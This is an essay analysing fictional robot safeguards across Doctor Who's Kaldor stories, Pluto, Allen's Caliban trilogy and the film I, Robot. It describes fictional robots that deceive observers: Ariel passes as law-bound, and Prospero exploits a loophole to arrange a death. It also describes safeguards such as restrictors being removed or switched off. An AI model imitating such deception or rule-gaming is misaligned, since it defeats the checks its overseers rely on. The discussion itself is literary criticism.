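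The forecast still seems too strong for what happened, because no robot on Storm Mine 4 went wrong by itself. An accurate announcement would have said that one man with rare skills reprogrammed some robots, that he was dead, and that other robots had behaved well. People can accept news of sabotage, but they would have been frightened to learn how little equipment he needed. He did the work in a small workshop on a moving vehicle, with an ordinary robot technician's tool, and anyone who heard that might have had less trust in the robot giving the massage.

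### Robophobia

Even before the murders, some people on Kaldor cannot bear to be near robots. The serial calls this robophobia, or Grimwade's syndrome. *The Robots of Death (Part 4)*, on Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki, quotes the Doctor defining it as "an unreasoning dread of robots." He explains that most living creatures communicate through movement, eye contact and expression. These robots look human but give no such signals, so living with them is like being surrounded by walking, talking dead men. He says this causes paranoia and even personality breakdown in some people.

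The definition sounds much like Asimov's description of the Frankenstein complex as an unreasoning fear, and Tessier treats the two as the same thing. The Doctor's explanation is closer to the uncanny valley, because it depends on the robots having human faces that never move. Somebody with this condition might be comfortable with a robot shaped like a cart. Proof that the safeguard could not fail would not reassure them, because their fear does not come from any belief about the safeguard.

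Poul's breakdown involves both kinds of fear. He has been living among robots, with one as his partner, and he functions well until he finds blood on a robot's hand. He then hides in the robot repair room, calls the robots "the walking dead", and tries to hand Leela over to them in the hope that they will leave him alone. By then he has good reason for his dread, because robots really are killing the crew. He has just seen proof of something he had declared impossible, and seeing it leaves him unable to tell anyone.

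An earlier case had already misled the crew. Ten years before, Zilda's brother panicked among the robots on one of Uvanov's tours, ran outside and died. His father hid the cause, robophobia, so that nobody would think the boy a coward. As a result, people believed that Uvanov had left him to die rather than interrupt the mining. Zilda searches Uvanov's cabin, calls the control room in hysterics, and shouts that he did it. The others assume she means the murders, and a robot kills her before anyone can ask. Poul, the company's investigator, finds Uvanov standing over her body and relieves him of command, suspecting the wrong man because of the family's lie.

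Poul never fully recovers. In Boucher's sequel, the novel *Corpse Marker* (1999), he remembers nothing of Storm Mine 4 and knows that his partner there was a robot only because other people told him. In the later audio series *The Robots*, according to Winter Is Coming's *Doctor Who review* (2020), he has a milder form of the condition and lives away from the capital and from most people when a murder near his home tempts him back to detective work.

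### Ore raiders

The Doctor and Leela leave before the rescue ship arrives. The three remaining witnesses, Uvanov, the pilot Toos and Poul, all work for the Company, which also governs Kaldor. According to Tardis Wiki's *Corpse Marker (novel)*, the Company abandons Storm Mine 4 to sink into the desert and announces that the crew died fighting ore raiders. It keeps the recordings of the survivors' interviews confidential and classifies the fact that a probe can turn a robot into a killer. Very few people outside the Company's board know the truth.

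The Company hides the massacre for the reason the Doctor gave Leela, to prevent the end of civilization on Kaldor. In a later story, we learn that it also feared followers of Capel might try to repeat his work. That fear is a good reason to keep the method secret but a much weaker reason to lie about the deaths, although just knowing that someone had succeeded might have encouraged imitators.

For several years, the cover-up keeps people from giving up their robots. But it doesn't make the robots safer, and it leaves the public unable to judge any story about them. Taren Capel's name gets out anyway, and by the time of the novel, a cult called the Tarenists carries corpse markers engraved with his initials. Strange Horizons explains that a religious group opposed to robots has reversed his motives. Capel wanted to free robots by killing people, but the group believes that he hated robots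 and made them kill to force the Company to give them up. The Company cannot correct this without admitting that he made robots kill.

Members of the elite are no better informed. Smith, in a guide to *Corpse Marker*, quotes an early scene in which Roatson, whose family has long had a place on the board, hears the story of the massacre and says, "I don't think Taren Capel ever existed." Someone in the scene also claims that nobody could have altered the robots, even in a fully equipped laboratory. The crew of Storm Mine 4 had said much the same, and the mistake persists because the evidence that refuted it is kept secret.

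The people who know about the massacre have an advantage over everyone else. Strange Horizons attributes Uvanov's rise within the Company partly to his having survived it. Some of the old families' executives feel threatened by upstarts like him, so they hire a strategist named Carnell to destroy the public's trust in the current robots. The Company could then introduce a new class of cyborgs, and frightened citizens would turn to their traditional rulers for stability. Robots begin killing again, this time in the city. The ruling class had concealed the massacre to prevent a panic, but now it tries to cause one because it expects to benefit. The plan fails when the Doctor and Leela return, and Carnell gives Uvanov the leverage he needs to take over the Company. A second cover-up follows. According to a line Smith quotes, officials will blame activists, Tarenists, freak weather or "whatever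 seems conveniently plausible".

### A massacre that robots did not commit

Big Finish's *Doctor Who* audio drama *Robophobia* (2011), by Nicholas Briggs, takes place within months of the killings on Storm Mine 4. According to the publisher's summary, "nothing has ever been officially confirmed", but there is a rumor that robots nearly wiped out a crew.

Tardis Wiki's *Robophobia (audio story)* gives the full plot. The spaceship *Lorelei* is carrying more than 157,000 deactivated robots to the planet Ventalis. The Company has put an agent, Tal Karus, aboard to watch for followers of Capel. In his cabin he has a report on the massacre, and he has told a security officer, Cravnet, that some robots on a mining vehicle went bad. Then a security camera records a robot strangling Karus. Two more people die, and someone finds a bloody robot hand beside one of the bodies. When Cravnet repeats the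 rumor to Farel, the chief of security, Farel tells him to pass it on to the other officers.

Farel is the killer, disguised with a robot's face and hands. He blames the robots around his wife for letting her die in a sandstorm, although Hogan Reviews' *Doctor Who* (2018) notes that they had gathered round to shield her. He broadcasts a fake declaration of revolt in a robot's voice and sets the ship on course to destroy Ventalis. He plans to escape as the only survivor and warn everyone else. Green, in *Doctor Who*, says that people would then hold the robots responsible and deactivate others like them en masse.

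The Company's silence makes Farel's work easier. If it had published the facts, the crew would have known that the robots on Storm Mine 4 killed because somebody had tampered with their brains, and they could have checked the *Lorelei*'s robots for tampering. Instead, they have only a rumor that robots sometimes turn on people. That is enough for Cravnet, who is robophobic, to shoot a robot that has done nothing to him. The truth comes out when Liv Chenka, the ship's medical technician, examines the wounds and finds that a robot's hand made them, but with only the strength of a human.

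Knowing the truth about Storm Mine 4 would not have protected the crew completely. Jones (2022) observes in *Death and The Robots* that listeners who remember the earlier serial see a robot commit the first murder and naturally blame robots for the rest. These listeners know more than anyone on the *Lorelei* except the Doctor, and the hoax is designed to fool people with that knowledge. In the end, the robots stay aboard to steer the ship into the sun, and the Doctor asks that, before they burn, they send Ventalis an account of what happened.

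Liv goes home for a year in *The Robots*, a series of eighteen audio plays released between 2019 and 2023. In "Do No Harm", one of the plays, 734 scientists have died in a laboratory explosion, and Doctor Who Reviews' *The Robots Volume Two* reports that the public wants someone to answer for it. The authorities put a robot on trial. Big Finish asks in its synopsis, "who better to be prosecuted than a robot?" The Company once invented human raiders to take the blame for robots, but here a robot is the convenient defendant because convicting it could spare its makers and owners awkward questions.

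Even then, most people have no explanation for what happened on Storm Mine 4. Aggas (2020), in *Doctor Who review*, recounts that Liv and her sister start looking into the mine's survivors after an attack by an organization called the Sons of Kaldor. Simpson, in *Doctor Who*, finds hints that more happened than Capel's uprising. According to We Are Cult, Kaldor could fall into anarchy at any moment by the fourth set of plays. The Doctor predicted roughly this, but the old massacre can't be the only cause, because the robots, the technology and the planet's politics are all changing at once.

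### The detective who does not know he killed

In *Pluto*, a police force hides a killing by one of its own officers. Naoki Urasawa created the manga with Takashi Nagasaki between 2003 and 2009, and it became an animated Netflix series in 2023. It retells "The Greatest Robot on Earth", a story from Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*.

The robot law in *Pluto* comes from Tezuka, not Asimov. Tezuka's rules forbid robots to injure or kill people, but they also forbid them to print money, and to leave the country or change their faces without permission. They are statutes for a population of robots. Unlike Asimov's laws, they aren't ranked and include no general duty to rescue people. In *Pluto*, robots marry, hold jobs and adopt children, and the law gives them rights. Article 13 of the same law forbids them to harm or kill human beings, and almost everyone assumes they can't. The one acknowledged exception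 is Brau 1589, a robot who killed a person eight years earlier and whose mind showed no defect when experts examined it.

Gesicht, a robot detective at Europol, is investigating a series of murders of powerful robots and of people connected with them. He has a recurring nightmare that he cannot explain. Some years earlier, he and his wife had adopted a robot boy. A man who preyed on robot children abducted the boy and destroyed him. Gesicht found the man and shot him. Europol covered up the killing and erased Gesicht's memories of it and of the boy.

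The dead man's brother, Adolf Haas, belongs to a secret anti-robot organization called KR. He learns that the wounds point to the weapon built into Gesicht's arm. Haas wants revenge, while KR sees a chance to discredit the laws that give robots their rights, because the killer is one of the most advanced robots in the world and a policeman. But KR soon decides that Haas has become a danger to it and tries to kill him. Europol assigns Gesicht to protect him. Gesicht defends Haas and his family against KR and gets closer to finding out what he did, but somebody destroys Gesicht before any court can try him.

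KR has a much stronger case than the Tarenists. The Tarenists believe a false story about Capel, and Farel has to fake his evidence, but KR is right that a robot killed a man and that the police hid it. The cover-up also lets KR accuse the humans in charge. That accusation is true even though the leaders' treatment of Haas shows that they care little about justice for his family.

Europol's method also undermines the law it protects. If Gesicht is a person with rights, he should have faced a court, as a human father would have, where a lawyer could have told the judges about the murdered child. By deleting the memory, his superiors treat him as expensive equipment in need of repair. They also deprive themselves of an explanation for the killing. Nobody had reprogrammed Gesicht the way Capel reprogrammed his robots, or misled him about what he was doing. He killed out of grief and hatred,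 and investigators had good reason to study his memory of it to learn whether other robots might do the same.

The Company's robots on Kaldor have no rights to lose, but the Company fears that people would panic and switch off the machines that mine the ore and look after the children, which would stop the economy. Europol has less reason to fear that anybody will go hungry. A public trial would raise the questions of whether robots should keep their legal rights, whether one should carry a gun for the police, and who else in the agency had known. Courts and parliaments can argue about these questions for years without society collapsing. Europol therefore has a weaker excuse for secrecy than the Company, which could at least imagine that it was keeping people alive. Europol also owes Haas an explanation, even though he belongs to a hateful organization, because a police officer shot his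 brother and the police kept it from him.

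## The Caliban trilogy: a society that cannot afford to doubt its robots

The Company on Kaldor hid a massacre because it feared that people would give up the robots they depended on. There is more reason for that fear on Inferno, the planet where Roger MacBride Allen set *Caliban* (1993), *Inferno* (1994) and *Utopia* (1996). Its people have left nearly all their work to robots for so long that few could do it themselves. The climate is also failing, and hardly anyone has the will to repair it.

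The novels are set among Asimov's Spacers, after *Robots and Empire*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Allen, Roger MacBride* describes *Caliban* as an authorized sequel that finds new variations on Asimov's plots about the Laws. According to the publisher's description on Open Library's *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* page, Asimov approved the book and cooperated on it, although he died the year before it came out.

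### Thirty seconds without a robot

When Earth banned robots, the Spacers left with theirs, settled fifty worlds, and then stopped expanding. The people who stayed behind later colonized the galaxy without robots. Their descendants, the Settlers, think robots have made the Spacers idle. In Allen's preface to *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*, an imaginary historian calls the quarrel "a theological battle", because both sides argue mostly from faith, fear and tradition. Inferno, one of the weakest Spacer worlds, has had to invite Settler engineers to save its climate.

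Alvar Kresh, the sheriff of the city of Hades, is unusually independent for an Infernal. A robot wakes and dresses him, but he can fly his own aircar, which most people consider beneath them. Only when he is alone can he drink coffee and steer with one hand, because a robot would seize the controls at the first wrong move. He reflects that no Spacer could last thirty seconds without robots. An Infernal would sooner leave the house naked than without a robot. Pedestrians cross the street wherever they like and expect the robot drivers to avoid them. When an ambulance comes, the human doctor watches while robots treat the patient.

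The politician Simcor Beddle has taken this further than most. A robot pulls out his chair when he moves a finger, and a robot takes his teacup when he holds it out without looking. Another robot does nothing but stand behind a door and listen for footsteps, so that it can open the door in time.

People this dependent on robots still know that robots can be deceived. Kresh's department employs roboticists who deal mainly with swindlers, some of whom make a decent living by talking household robots into revealing their owners' bank codes. Nobody concludes from this that robots are unsafe, because the swindles cost money and everyone is sure that the First Law protects their lives.

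### Two trails of footprints

Fredda Leving, one of the best roboticists on the planet, is struck on the head one night and left bleeding on a laboratory floor. She survives but cannot remember the attack. Two trails of bloody robot footprints lead away from her through different doors.

The maintenance robot that found her, Daabor 5132, knows that she may die if it does nothing and that clumsy help may kill her, so the two halves of the First Law conflict. Donald, the sheriff's robot assistant, questions it gently as its speech deteriorates. He learns that somebody had ordered the laboratory's other robots into another wing, as on earlier evenings, and told them not to mention it. Then Daabor 5132 realizes that the order to leave led to a human being's injury, and its brain fails. This is common on Inferno, where a robot that discovers a victim will typically call for help and collapse,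 so the police regularly lose their best witness to the First Law.

Leving built Donald herself and adjusted his response to the Laws so that he could bear police work. Donald sees what the footprints mean and cannot accept it. When Kresh arrives, Donald tells him only that he cannot interpret the evidence satisfactorily. Kresh knows that Donald drops hints when something troubles him, and he soon sees the problem. Kresh decides the evidence must be wrong, because a robot could not have done this under the First Law.

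Tonya Welton, the leader of the Settlers on Inferno, then walks in and concludes that somebody staged the scene to look like a robot's crime. The Settlers hate robots, yet she seems as sure of the First Law as Kresh is.

In "Evidence", Calvin made the same inference when she explained that breaking a Law would prove Stephen Byerley human. The inference is sound as long as every robot has the Laws, and on Inferno every robot has had them for thousands of years. Two reviewers disagree about how well placed Kresh is to question it. smcleish (2002), in *Isaac Asimov's Caliban by Roger MacBride Allen*, thinks that his job and intelligence make him enough of an outsider to play the part of Asimov's detective Elijah Baley. Dunn (1999), in *Caliban, by Roger MacBride-Allen*, finds him a weaker detective than Baley because he has always lived on Inferno. Dunn is more convincing about the footprints,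 since Kresh sees the blood on the floor and asks who could have faked it, whereas Baley, who grew up among people who resented robots, asked what the First Law left out.

### Whom the public would blame

Kresh's most urgent worry that night is a riot against the Settlers. Welton tells him that Leving has been working for her, and he advises her to keep it quiet. He explains that Infernals regard Leving as a planetary asset and will see an attack on a leading roboticist as sabotage. Many will blame the Settlers even without knowing of the connection. If they learn of it, they will be certain the Settlers are responsible, whether or not that is true.

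A public that blames the Settlers still trusts its robots, but the footprints would threaten that trust too. Like a Solarian, an Infernal who stopped trusting robots would still need them to prepare his food, fly his aircar and treat his illnesses. The police who would have to keep order also rely on robots. Solarians lived far apart on their estates, but Hades is a city, where a panic could turn into a riot.

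So Kresh has good reason to keep the footprints quiet until he can explain them. But the same reasons make him slow to consider the explanation he dreads. According to Dunn, the police take a long time to realize that the robot they are chasing does not know the Three Laws, even though he keeps showing it.

Beddle, meanwhile, has a use for the crime. He leads the Ironheads, a uniformed movement that wants every Infernal to have as many robots as possible. Its members value the freedom and comfort that robots provide, which they consider a Spacer's birthright. They have no special regard for the robots themselves and treat their own more harshly than most people do. On the morning after the attack, Beddle is planning a riot in Settlertown, the Settlers' enclave in Hades. His followers are troublemakers who get restless when he gives them nothing to do.

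Beddle has informants in the sheriff's department and knows everything Kresh knows about the case. That presumably includes the footprints, which don't help Beddle's campaign for more robots. Leving's injury suits him better, because he has heard a recording of one of her lectures, considers it treason, and is pleased that she seems unlikely to give another.

The Settlers do not behave much better. Welton uses her right to protect her employees to force her way into the investigation, and she seizes on Donald's suggestion of a political motive. She does this partly because she is in love with Gubber Anshaw, the roboticist in whose laboratory Leving was found. Dunn complains that she and Leving's staff plant so many false clues that the investigation bogs down. Some ordinary Settlers despise robots and go "robot bashing", wrecking them for fun and relying on the First Law to stop them from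 fighting back. According to The Science Fiction Review's *Isaac Asimov's Caliban by Roger MacBride Allen*, one such gang picks on the fugitive robot, and several Settlers are injured as he escapes.

### Leving tells the Spacers what is wrong with them

Leving gives two public lectures, and Beddle has a recording of the first. In a passage from it that Switzer (2024) quotes in *Caliban*, she says Spacers have "firm, unquestioned faith" in robots and yet "despise the thing" they worship. Beddle, for example, would use a riot to defend robots, but he never looks at the one that takes his cup.

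Fredda Leving gives the second lecture within days of being attacked, while the police are still hunting the robot they suspect of trying to kill her. She goes through the Three Laws and argues that they have damaged people as well as robots. A robot that must prevent every harm will not let its owner take a risk, and one that must obey every order leaves its owner nothing to do. This Week at the Library's *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (2011) identifies people's reliance on robots as her main motive. She then reveals that her laboratory has built robots with different Laws, and that they will work with the Settlers to repair the planet. The Ironheads and Settlers in the hall nearly riot.

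The Ironheads are angry because Leving tells them that robots are ruining them by working exactly as promised. They could answer a charge that robots are dangerous by pointing to the First Law, but the Law doesn't answer her argument. They would have to show that they could still look after themselves, and the state of their planet suggests they can't.

Her timing makes the news harder to accept. Leving has good reason to speak soon because the climate is getting worse, but the public has to judge her new robots without knowing that another of her experiments is walking around Hades. Her colleague Jomaine Terach knows about it, and when Kresh questions him, he gives away a few facts about the laboratory's research to keep the conversation off the Three Laws. Donald, who can measure a witness's stress as a lie detector does, notices that Terach is steering them away from something but cannot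 tell what.

### A brain that can do without the Laws

Terach reveals that the laboratory uses a new kind of brain. The basic design of the positronic brain has not changed for thousands of years, and nobody can leave the Three Laws out of it. Anshaw has invented a more flexible replacement, the gravitonic brain. Its makers can give it the Three Laws, other Laws, or none. Robotics is a conservative field, and only Leving's laboratory was willing to use the new brain. Terach compares the rest of the profession to people who still travel in space with chemical rockets.

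smcleish, who writes as a programmer, finds this the weakest part of the novel. The hardest thing about making a machine follow the Laws would be defining words like "human" and "harm", which is a job for software. Even if the old brain held part of the Laws in its hardware, redesigning it would be easier than starting over with a new one. He adds that robots that freeze when two Laws conflict behave more like faulty programs than faulty machinery.

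This is a fair objection to the engineering, though Allen inherited the problem from Asimov. The invention also explains why the Spacers have stayed confident for so long. They have never had to check whether a robot has the Laws, because a robot without them could not have worked. Once gravitonic brains exist, the Spacers have to check, but they have been in the habit of not checking for thousands of years.

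For the new brains Leving has written four New Laws, which Allen prints beside the original three at the front of *Inferno*:

1. A robot may not injure a human being. The inaction clause is gone, as it was at Hyper Base, so a New Law robot has no duty to rescue anybody. A man can fly his aircar with one hand while such a robot looks on.
2. A robot must cooperate with human beings, except where cooperation would conflict with the First Law. The original Second Law required it to obey. A New Law robot can argue with people or decline a pointless order.
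3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the First Law. The original Third Law also gave way to orders, so that anyone could tell a robot to destroy itself. Nobody can do that to a New Law robot.
4. A robot may do anything it likes, unless this would violate one of the first three Laws. Nothing in the original set resembles this, and it assumes that a robot can like things.

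Unlike the original Laws, the New Laws do not form a single ranking, because cooperation and self-preservation both rank below the First Law but neither ranks above the other. If people ask a New Law robot to help with something that may destroy it, the Laws do not determine whether it should, and the robot has to decide for itself. Leving wants robots that can make such decisions because she wants people to have partners who will not do everything for them. But this also means that no one can tell a customer for certain what the robot will do in an emergency.

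Dunn considers the New Laws so vague that robots can take them to mean anything. In *Isaac Asimov's Inferno*, Bisson reads the second novel as being about what people owe to slaves they have created, and he calls the New Laws "chains of a different sort". Both criticisms are reasonable, because the New Laws are too loose to serve as a guarantee and still leave robots under rules that no human has to live by.

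### The robot with no Laws

Leving has also built a robot with no Laws. She names her robots after Shakespeare characters, and this one is Caliban, after the enslaved native of the island in *The Tempest*. She meant to keep him in the laboratory under controlled conditions to see what rules of conduct he would work out for himself. The designers have cut every reference to robots and Settlers from his store of information about the world. Building him violated some of the most basic Spacer laws.

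Caliban wakes for the first time standing over Leving's body, with one arm half raised and his fist clenched. He dips a finger in her blood to find out whether it is sticky. He senses that he ought to react strongly, with "some response that was not there at all", and then he walks out because he would rather be somewhere more pleasant, leaving one of the two trails of footprints.

The scene is chilling, but Caliban has not hurt anyone. He lacks other robots' impulse to help and has not yet learned a reason to. He is curious about everything, including the litter against a fence. He has information that leaving the scene of a crime is itself an offense, so he decides not to go back, which makes him look guilty to the police.

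The attacker is Ariel, the robot who accompanies Tonya Welton. When Welton first discusses the case with Kresh, Ariel stands behind her, and Kresh ignores the robot because, to him, robots don't count. Leving's laboratory had earlier run a double-blind experiment on two robots, one with the Three Laws and one without, so the experimenters did not know which was which. Ariel was the robot without the Laws, but she passed for the one with them and then lived among people as an ordinary servant.

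Kresh and Donald expose Ariel by staging a danger to a human being in front of the robots. She moves to help, but a moment late, because she has to decide to do what the First Law would make another robot do at once. Calvin tried almost the same test at Hyper Base, but Nestor 10 was too quick to be caught. Dunn wonders whether the test proves enough, since a New Law robot need not have moved at all. He concludes that it does, because Ariel's late start shows that she was imitating a Law she did not have.

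So no robot broke the First Law. Kresh correctly reasoned that a robot governed by it could not have attacked Leving, but he drew the wrong conclusion from that. People on Inferno say that robots cannot harm human beings, but they know only that the Three Laws prevent harm. They had always been able to treat the two statements as the same because every robot had the Laws. An onlooker cannot see what is inside a robot's brain. Ariel fetched and carried like any other robot, and Welton, who distrusted robots on principle, took Ariel everywhere with her.

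Roboticists could truthfully tell the public that the Three Laws had held, but this would comfort a man whose robot is cooking his dinner only if he could be sure which kind of robot he had.

### The usual suspects

By the time *Inferno* begins, about a year later, the authorities have cleared Caliban, and people know that he has no Laws. The planet's civilization has not collapsed. The New Law robots work on an island called Purgatory, where the Settlers are running the climate repairs. Each robot carries a restrictor, which shuts it down if it goes out of range of a signal from the island's central peak.

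This arrangement helps explain why the panic never came. Infernals can go on trusting their Three-Law robots because the robots they doubt have a different name and their own island. But the restrictors are another safeguard that people can remove for money. Smugglers bribe guards, take out the supposedly irremovable devices and ship robots off the island. Prospero, the leader of the New Law robots, pays them in cash. Everyone knows he can lie, yet his smuggler, a Settler named Fiyle, still tells him to hold a flashlight, forgetting that New Law robots need not obey. Prospero holds it because a runaway risks a blaster shot between the eyes and he dares not offend the man.

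Chanto Grieg, the planet's governor, gives a party at his residence on Purgatory to show that he is in charge. He bans nearly all robots from the party as a gesture to the Settlers, which Kresh considers a serious mistake. Somebody murders Grieg that evening. Caliban and Prospero had an appointment to plead with him after the party and appear to be the last to see him alive.

The Science Fiction Review's *Isaac Asimov's Inferno by Roger MacBride Allen* explains why suspicion falls on Caliban and Prospero. Caliban has no Law against killing, and Prospero has no duty to prevent a death. Neither fact is evidence that they killed Grieg. Most of the human guests could have killed him as easily, and a number of them had wanted to. Donald is so hostile to a robot capable of killing a human being that he is certain Caliban is guilty, and Dunn thinks this biases the investigation. Kresh trusts the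 two robots more than anyone else does.

In the first novel, Kresh and Welton looked for a human culprit even though the physical evidence pointed to a robot. Now people suspect robots almost before there is any evidence. They used to believe that no robot could kill and now believe that certain robots probably would, and either belief lets them name a culprit without examining the crime.

The killer is a hired man named Ottley Bissal. In Dunn's account, somebody starts a brawl at the party, Bissal slips in during the confusion, and the brawl brings out a force of security robots. The conspirators have tampered with these robots so that they can switch them off at the right moment. The First Law would have made the robots protect Grieg, but it has no effect on a robot that is switched off. The robots' presence makes the murder easier, because people think the governor is safe once they are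 on duty.

Grieg's death nearly causes the crisis that the footprints might have caused. Spacers and Settlers each have reason to blame the other, and Bisson describes a planet on the verge of civil war. Beddle's movement would gain if a robot were convicted, because it could then attack both the New Law robots and the policy that created them. Kresh prevents this by finding that humans were responsible.

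The novel also considers whether the robots themselves have a claim to freedom, as Caliban and Prospero argue about what a being must be like to deserve it. Donald argues that the Fourth New Law, by letting robots do whatever they like, makes them invent desires to fill their time. The Science Fiction Review suggests that this may be why so many of them try to leave Purgatory. People might say the same of themselves, but Leving cannot predict what her robots will want, so anyone who frees them is relying on those wants being harmless.

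### A controller that must be lied to

In *Utopia*, set about five years after the New Law robots began work on Purgatory, Kresh is governor and has married Leving. Most of Inferno's robots now work on the climate instead of waiting on people. According to The Science Fiction Review's *Isaac Asimov's Utopia by Roger MacBride Allen*, Kresh has put two machines in charge of the climate project. Unit Dee is a robotic brain, and Unit Dum is a conventional supercomputer that cannot think for itself.

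Dee has the original First Law, which should make her useless. Changing a planet's weather means that somebody will lose a harvest or drown in a flood, and a robot that may not cause harm or allow it could never choose. Her operators have therefore told her that Inferno does not exist, and she believes she is running a simulation with imaginary people. Leebig, the murderer in *The Naked Sun*, planned a similar deception for his warships. Dee's operators want to save lives, but they too get around the First Law by controlling what a robot knows.

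The scheme makes the planet depend on a secret, and this time the public knows more of it than the robot, Dee, does. Anyone who tells Dee the truth can stop the project, and a robot that hears of a person in danger may be obliged to tell her the truth.

Davlo Lentrall, a young scientist, proposes to break up a comet and use the pieces to dig a channel to the frozen north, which would create a new sea. The impact could save the climate or destroy the planet. In its description of the novel, the publisher asks whether robots built to protect people will let them take such a risk. Lentrall's own robot, Kaelor, will not. After saboteurs working for Welton destroy the data, the only known record of the comet's position is in Kaelor's memory. When Lentrall and Leving try to extract it, Kaelor kills himself because revealing the position might lead to people being harmed. Lentrall is so ashamed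 that he turns against his plan. The project survives only because Beddle's deputy, Jadelo Gildern, had stolen a copy of the data earlier and now gives it to Kresh.

The comet will land almost on top of Valhalla, the city that the New Law robots have built for themselves. They have time to leave, but Beddle sets out for Valhalla with a burrowing bomb, meant for geological surveys, to destroy them before they can get away. Then he vanishes. Searchers find his aircar and his wrecked robots, with a message on the door demanding money and an end to the comet plan in exchange for his life.

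Donald learns that a man named Beddle is missing in the impact zone, and the First Law requires him to act. He calls on other robots to search, and he tells Dee that the human beings in her simulation are real. She shuts down while the comet is approaching, leaving hardly any other way to steer it. Donald has put the whole planet in danger to save one man. Daneel's Zeroth Law would have let him weigh humanity against Beddle, but the First Law does not, and Donald's makers could not have faulted him for following it.

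### How Prospero kills without injuring

The ransom money leads investigators to an account held by Gildern, so a human plot seems likely. Caliban has given himself up before the police can come for him. In jail he talks to Gildern and Fiyle and works out that Prospero is holding Beddle.

Prospero has arranged matters so that Beddle will set off his own bomb if he tries to leave, and the comet will kill him if he stays. Prospero's First Law forbids him to injure a human being, but he reasons that he will not have injured Beddle, who will die either by his own movement or by the impact of a comet that human beings decided to drop.

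Calvin's example of the falling weight relies on the same gap in the Law, but her robot has to change its mind halfway through. Prospero plans the death from the start and satisfies the Law by leaving the final step to somebody else. This works only if "injure" is read so narrowly that a man who digs a pit and covers it with branches does not injure the person who falls in. The original inaction clause would have stopped Prospero however "injure" was read, because it would have required him to release Beddle.

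Prospero has better reasons than Ariel had. Beddle had come to murder the inhabitants of a city, and human law gives New Law robots little protection. A human in Prospero's place might plead self-defense for stopping the attack, but not for keeping a captive in the path of a falling comet.

Dunn's complaint that the New Laws could mean anything looks justified here. Yet the Law constrained Prospero. He could not just shoot Beddle, and the time he needed for his elaborate trap gave Caliban a chance to reach them. A New Law robot is more dangerous than one with the old Laws, but probably less dangerous than a human with the same grievance.

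### Laws that work too well

A reader could take the trilogy as a record of failed safeguards. Ariel has no Laws, the conspirators switch off the governor's guards, and Prospero finds a way to kill within the New Laws. On this reading, Allen is warning engineers not to leave out the inaction clause, sell brains without Laws, or assume that a device is irremovable because its maker says it is. Dunn fears that gravitonic brains would let somebody build an illegal army of robots without Laws, and nothing in the novels makes this impossible.

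No robot with the original Three Laws attacks anyone in these books. Such robots do harm by obeying the Laws. Daabor 5132 dies before it can finish its evidence, Kaelor destroys himself along with the plan that might save the planet, and Donald disables the machine that is steering a comet. For generations, robots have also met every wish so promptly that their owners have lost the ability to look after a world. The trilogy is more about this overprotection than about broken safeguards, and overprotection is the problem that more careful robot design could not have fixed.

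Publishers Weekly's review of *Caliban* (1993) criticizes Allen for missing chances to explore how robots forbidden to harm people can still endanger them in the long run by letting them become dependent. The first novel does spend more time on the chase than on this question. Asimov's Machines came to count dependence as harm, but they could see the whole economy. Each of Allen's robots prevents the harm it can see, and no single act of service does any damage. The robot behind Beddle's door can tell when he is about to bump into the door, but it cannot tell that a planet where people never open their own doors will one day be unable to save itself.

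Leving's remedy is to give people robots that will sometimes refuse them. Prospero shows that this is risky, and the safer course of taking robots away from households changes the Infernals as much as the New Laws do. Allen acknowledges that people cannot have both independence and complete protection.

The comet is still falling when Dee wakes and asks to speak to Kresh. She has confirmed that her operators lied to her. Caliban, who is flying to Valhalla, has told the searchers they can turn back because he has the situation under control, and Dee asks Kresh whether he believes it. Nothing in Caliban's brain prevents him from lying, or from leaving Beddle to die. Kresh can judge only by what Caliban has done in the years since he walked out of the laboratory, and he says he does believe it. Dee decides that she can guide the comet without breaking the First Law. When Caliban reaches Valhalla,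 he has to choose whether Prospero or Beddle will live, and he kills Prospero to save Beddle, who came to destroy the robots' city.

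## The film I, Robot: a suspected killing before a product launch

In Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004), set in Chicago in 2035, nearly everyone trusts robots because of how they have behaved for years, which is also why Kresh trusts Caliban. Early on, the police detective Del Spooner chases a robot running down the street with a purse and discovers that it is bringing its owner her inhaler. His lieutenant, John Bergin, asks how many robots have ever committed a crime, and Spooner has to admit that none has.

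### A murder mystery that acquired the Three Laws

The film began as "Hardwired", an original script that Jeff Vintar sold to Disney in 1995, as he recounts in Screenwriters Utopia's *Jeff Vintar was Hardwired for I,ROBOT* (2004). The script was a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, set on one floor of a building, with a human detective and robots, computers and holograms as suspects. The last Disney draft he saw had marines fighting a monster on a space station. Twentieth Century Fox took over the project around 1999, then acquired the rights to Asimov's *I, Robot* and asked Vintar to combine the two.

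Vintar renamed his heroine Susan Calvin, called the company U.S. Robotics, and added the Three Laws. He also borrowed the hiding scene from "Little Lost Robot", and told the interviewer, "That is really it." In his draft screenplay of August 2002, the victim is still a Dr. Hogenmiller, shot behind a locked door. Calvin is assuring Spooner that no robot can hurt him when one rises from a heap of spare parts and takes his gun. After Will Smith agreed to play Spooner, Akiva Goldsman rewrote the script with more action, and the number of robots in the hiding scene rose from about fifty to a thousand. The film is credited only as "suggested" by Asimov's book.

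### The company's case for silence

U.S. Robotics is about to release the NS-5, a household robot that can cook, mind children and balance a checkbook. According to the studio's *I, Robot Retail Pressbook* (2004), the release will triple the number of robots in the United States, to one for every five people, and make the company the most powerful in history. Just before the launch, the company's co-founder, Alfred Lanning, falls to his death from his office window.

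The police call Lanning's death a suicide. Spooner, summoned by a hologram Lanning left behind, notices that the window is security glass, which an old man could hardly have broken. Since nobody else entered or left the room, he suspects a robot. Calvin tells him that a robot could no more commit murder than a human could walk on water. Then an NS-5 called Sonny leaps out of hiding, ignores her order to shut down, and escapes. The police catch him at the company's factory.

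Lawrence Robertson, who runs U.S. Robotics, comes to the police station to reclaim Sonny as his property. He argues that murder is the killing of one human being by another, so a machine cannot commit it. Even if Sonny did kill Lanning, he says, it would be only an industrial accident, a position that Christianity Today's review also mentions. He takes Sonny away, and a gag order stops the police from suggesting in public that a robot may have killed somebody. Robertson says he wants to prevent an irrational panic.

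Robertson's legal point is correct but doesn't justify how he uses it. If a factory saw killed its operator, inspectors would want to examine the saw before the manufacturer took it back, and to find out who else owned one. Robertson calls the death an accident, then avoids the inquiry an accident would normally bring. The public has only the police's first finding, that Lanning killed himself.

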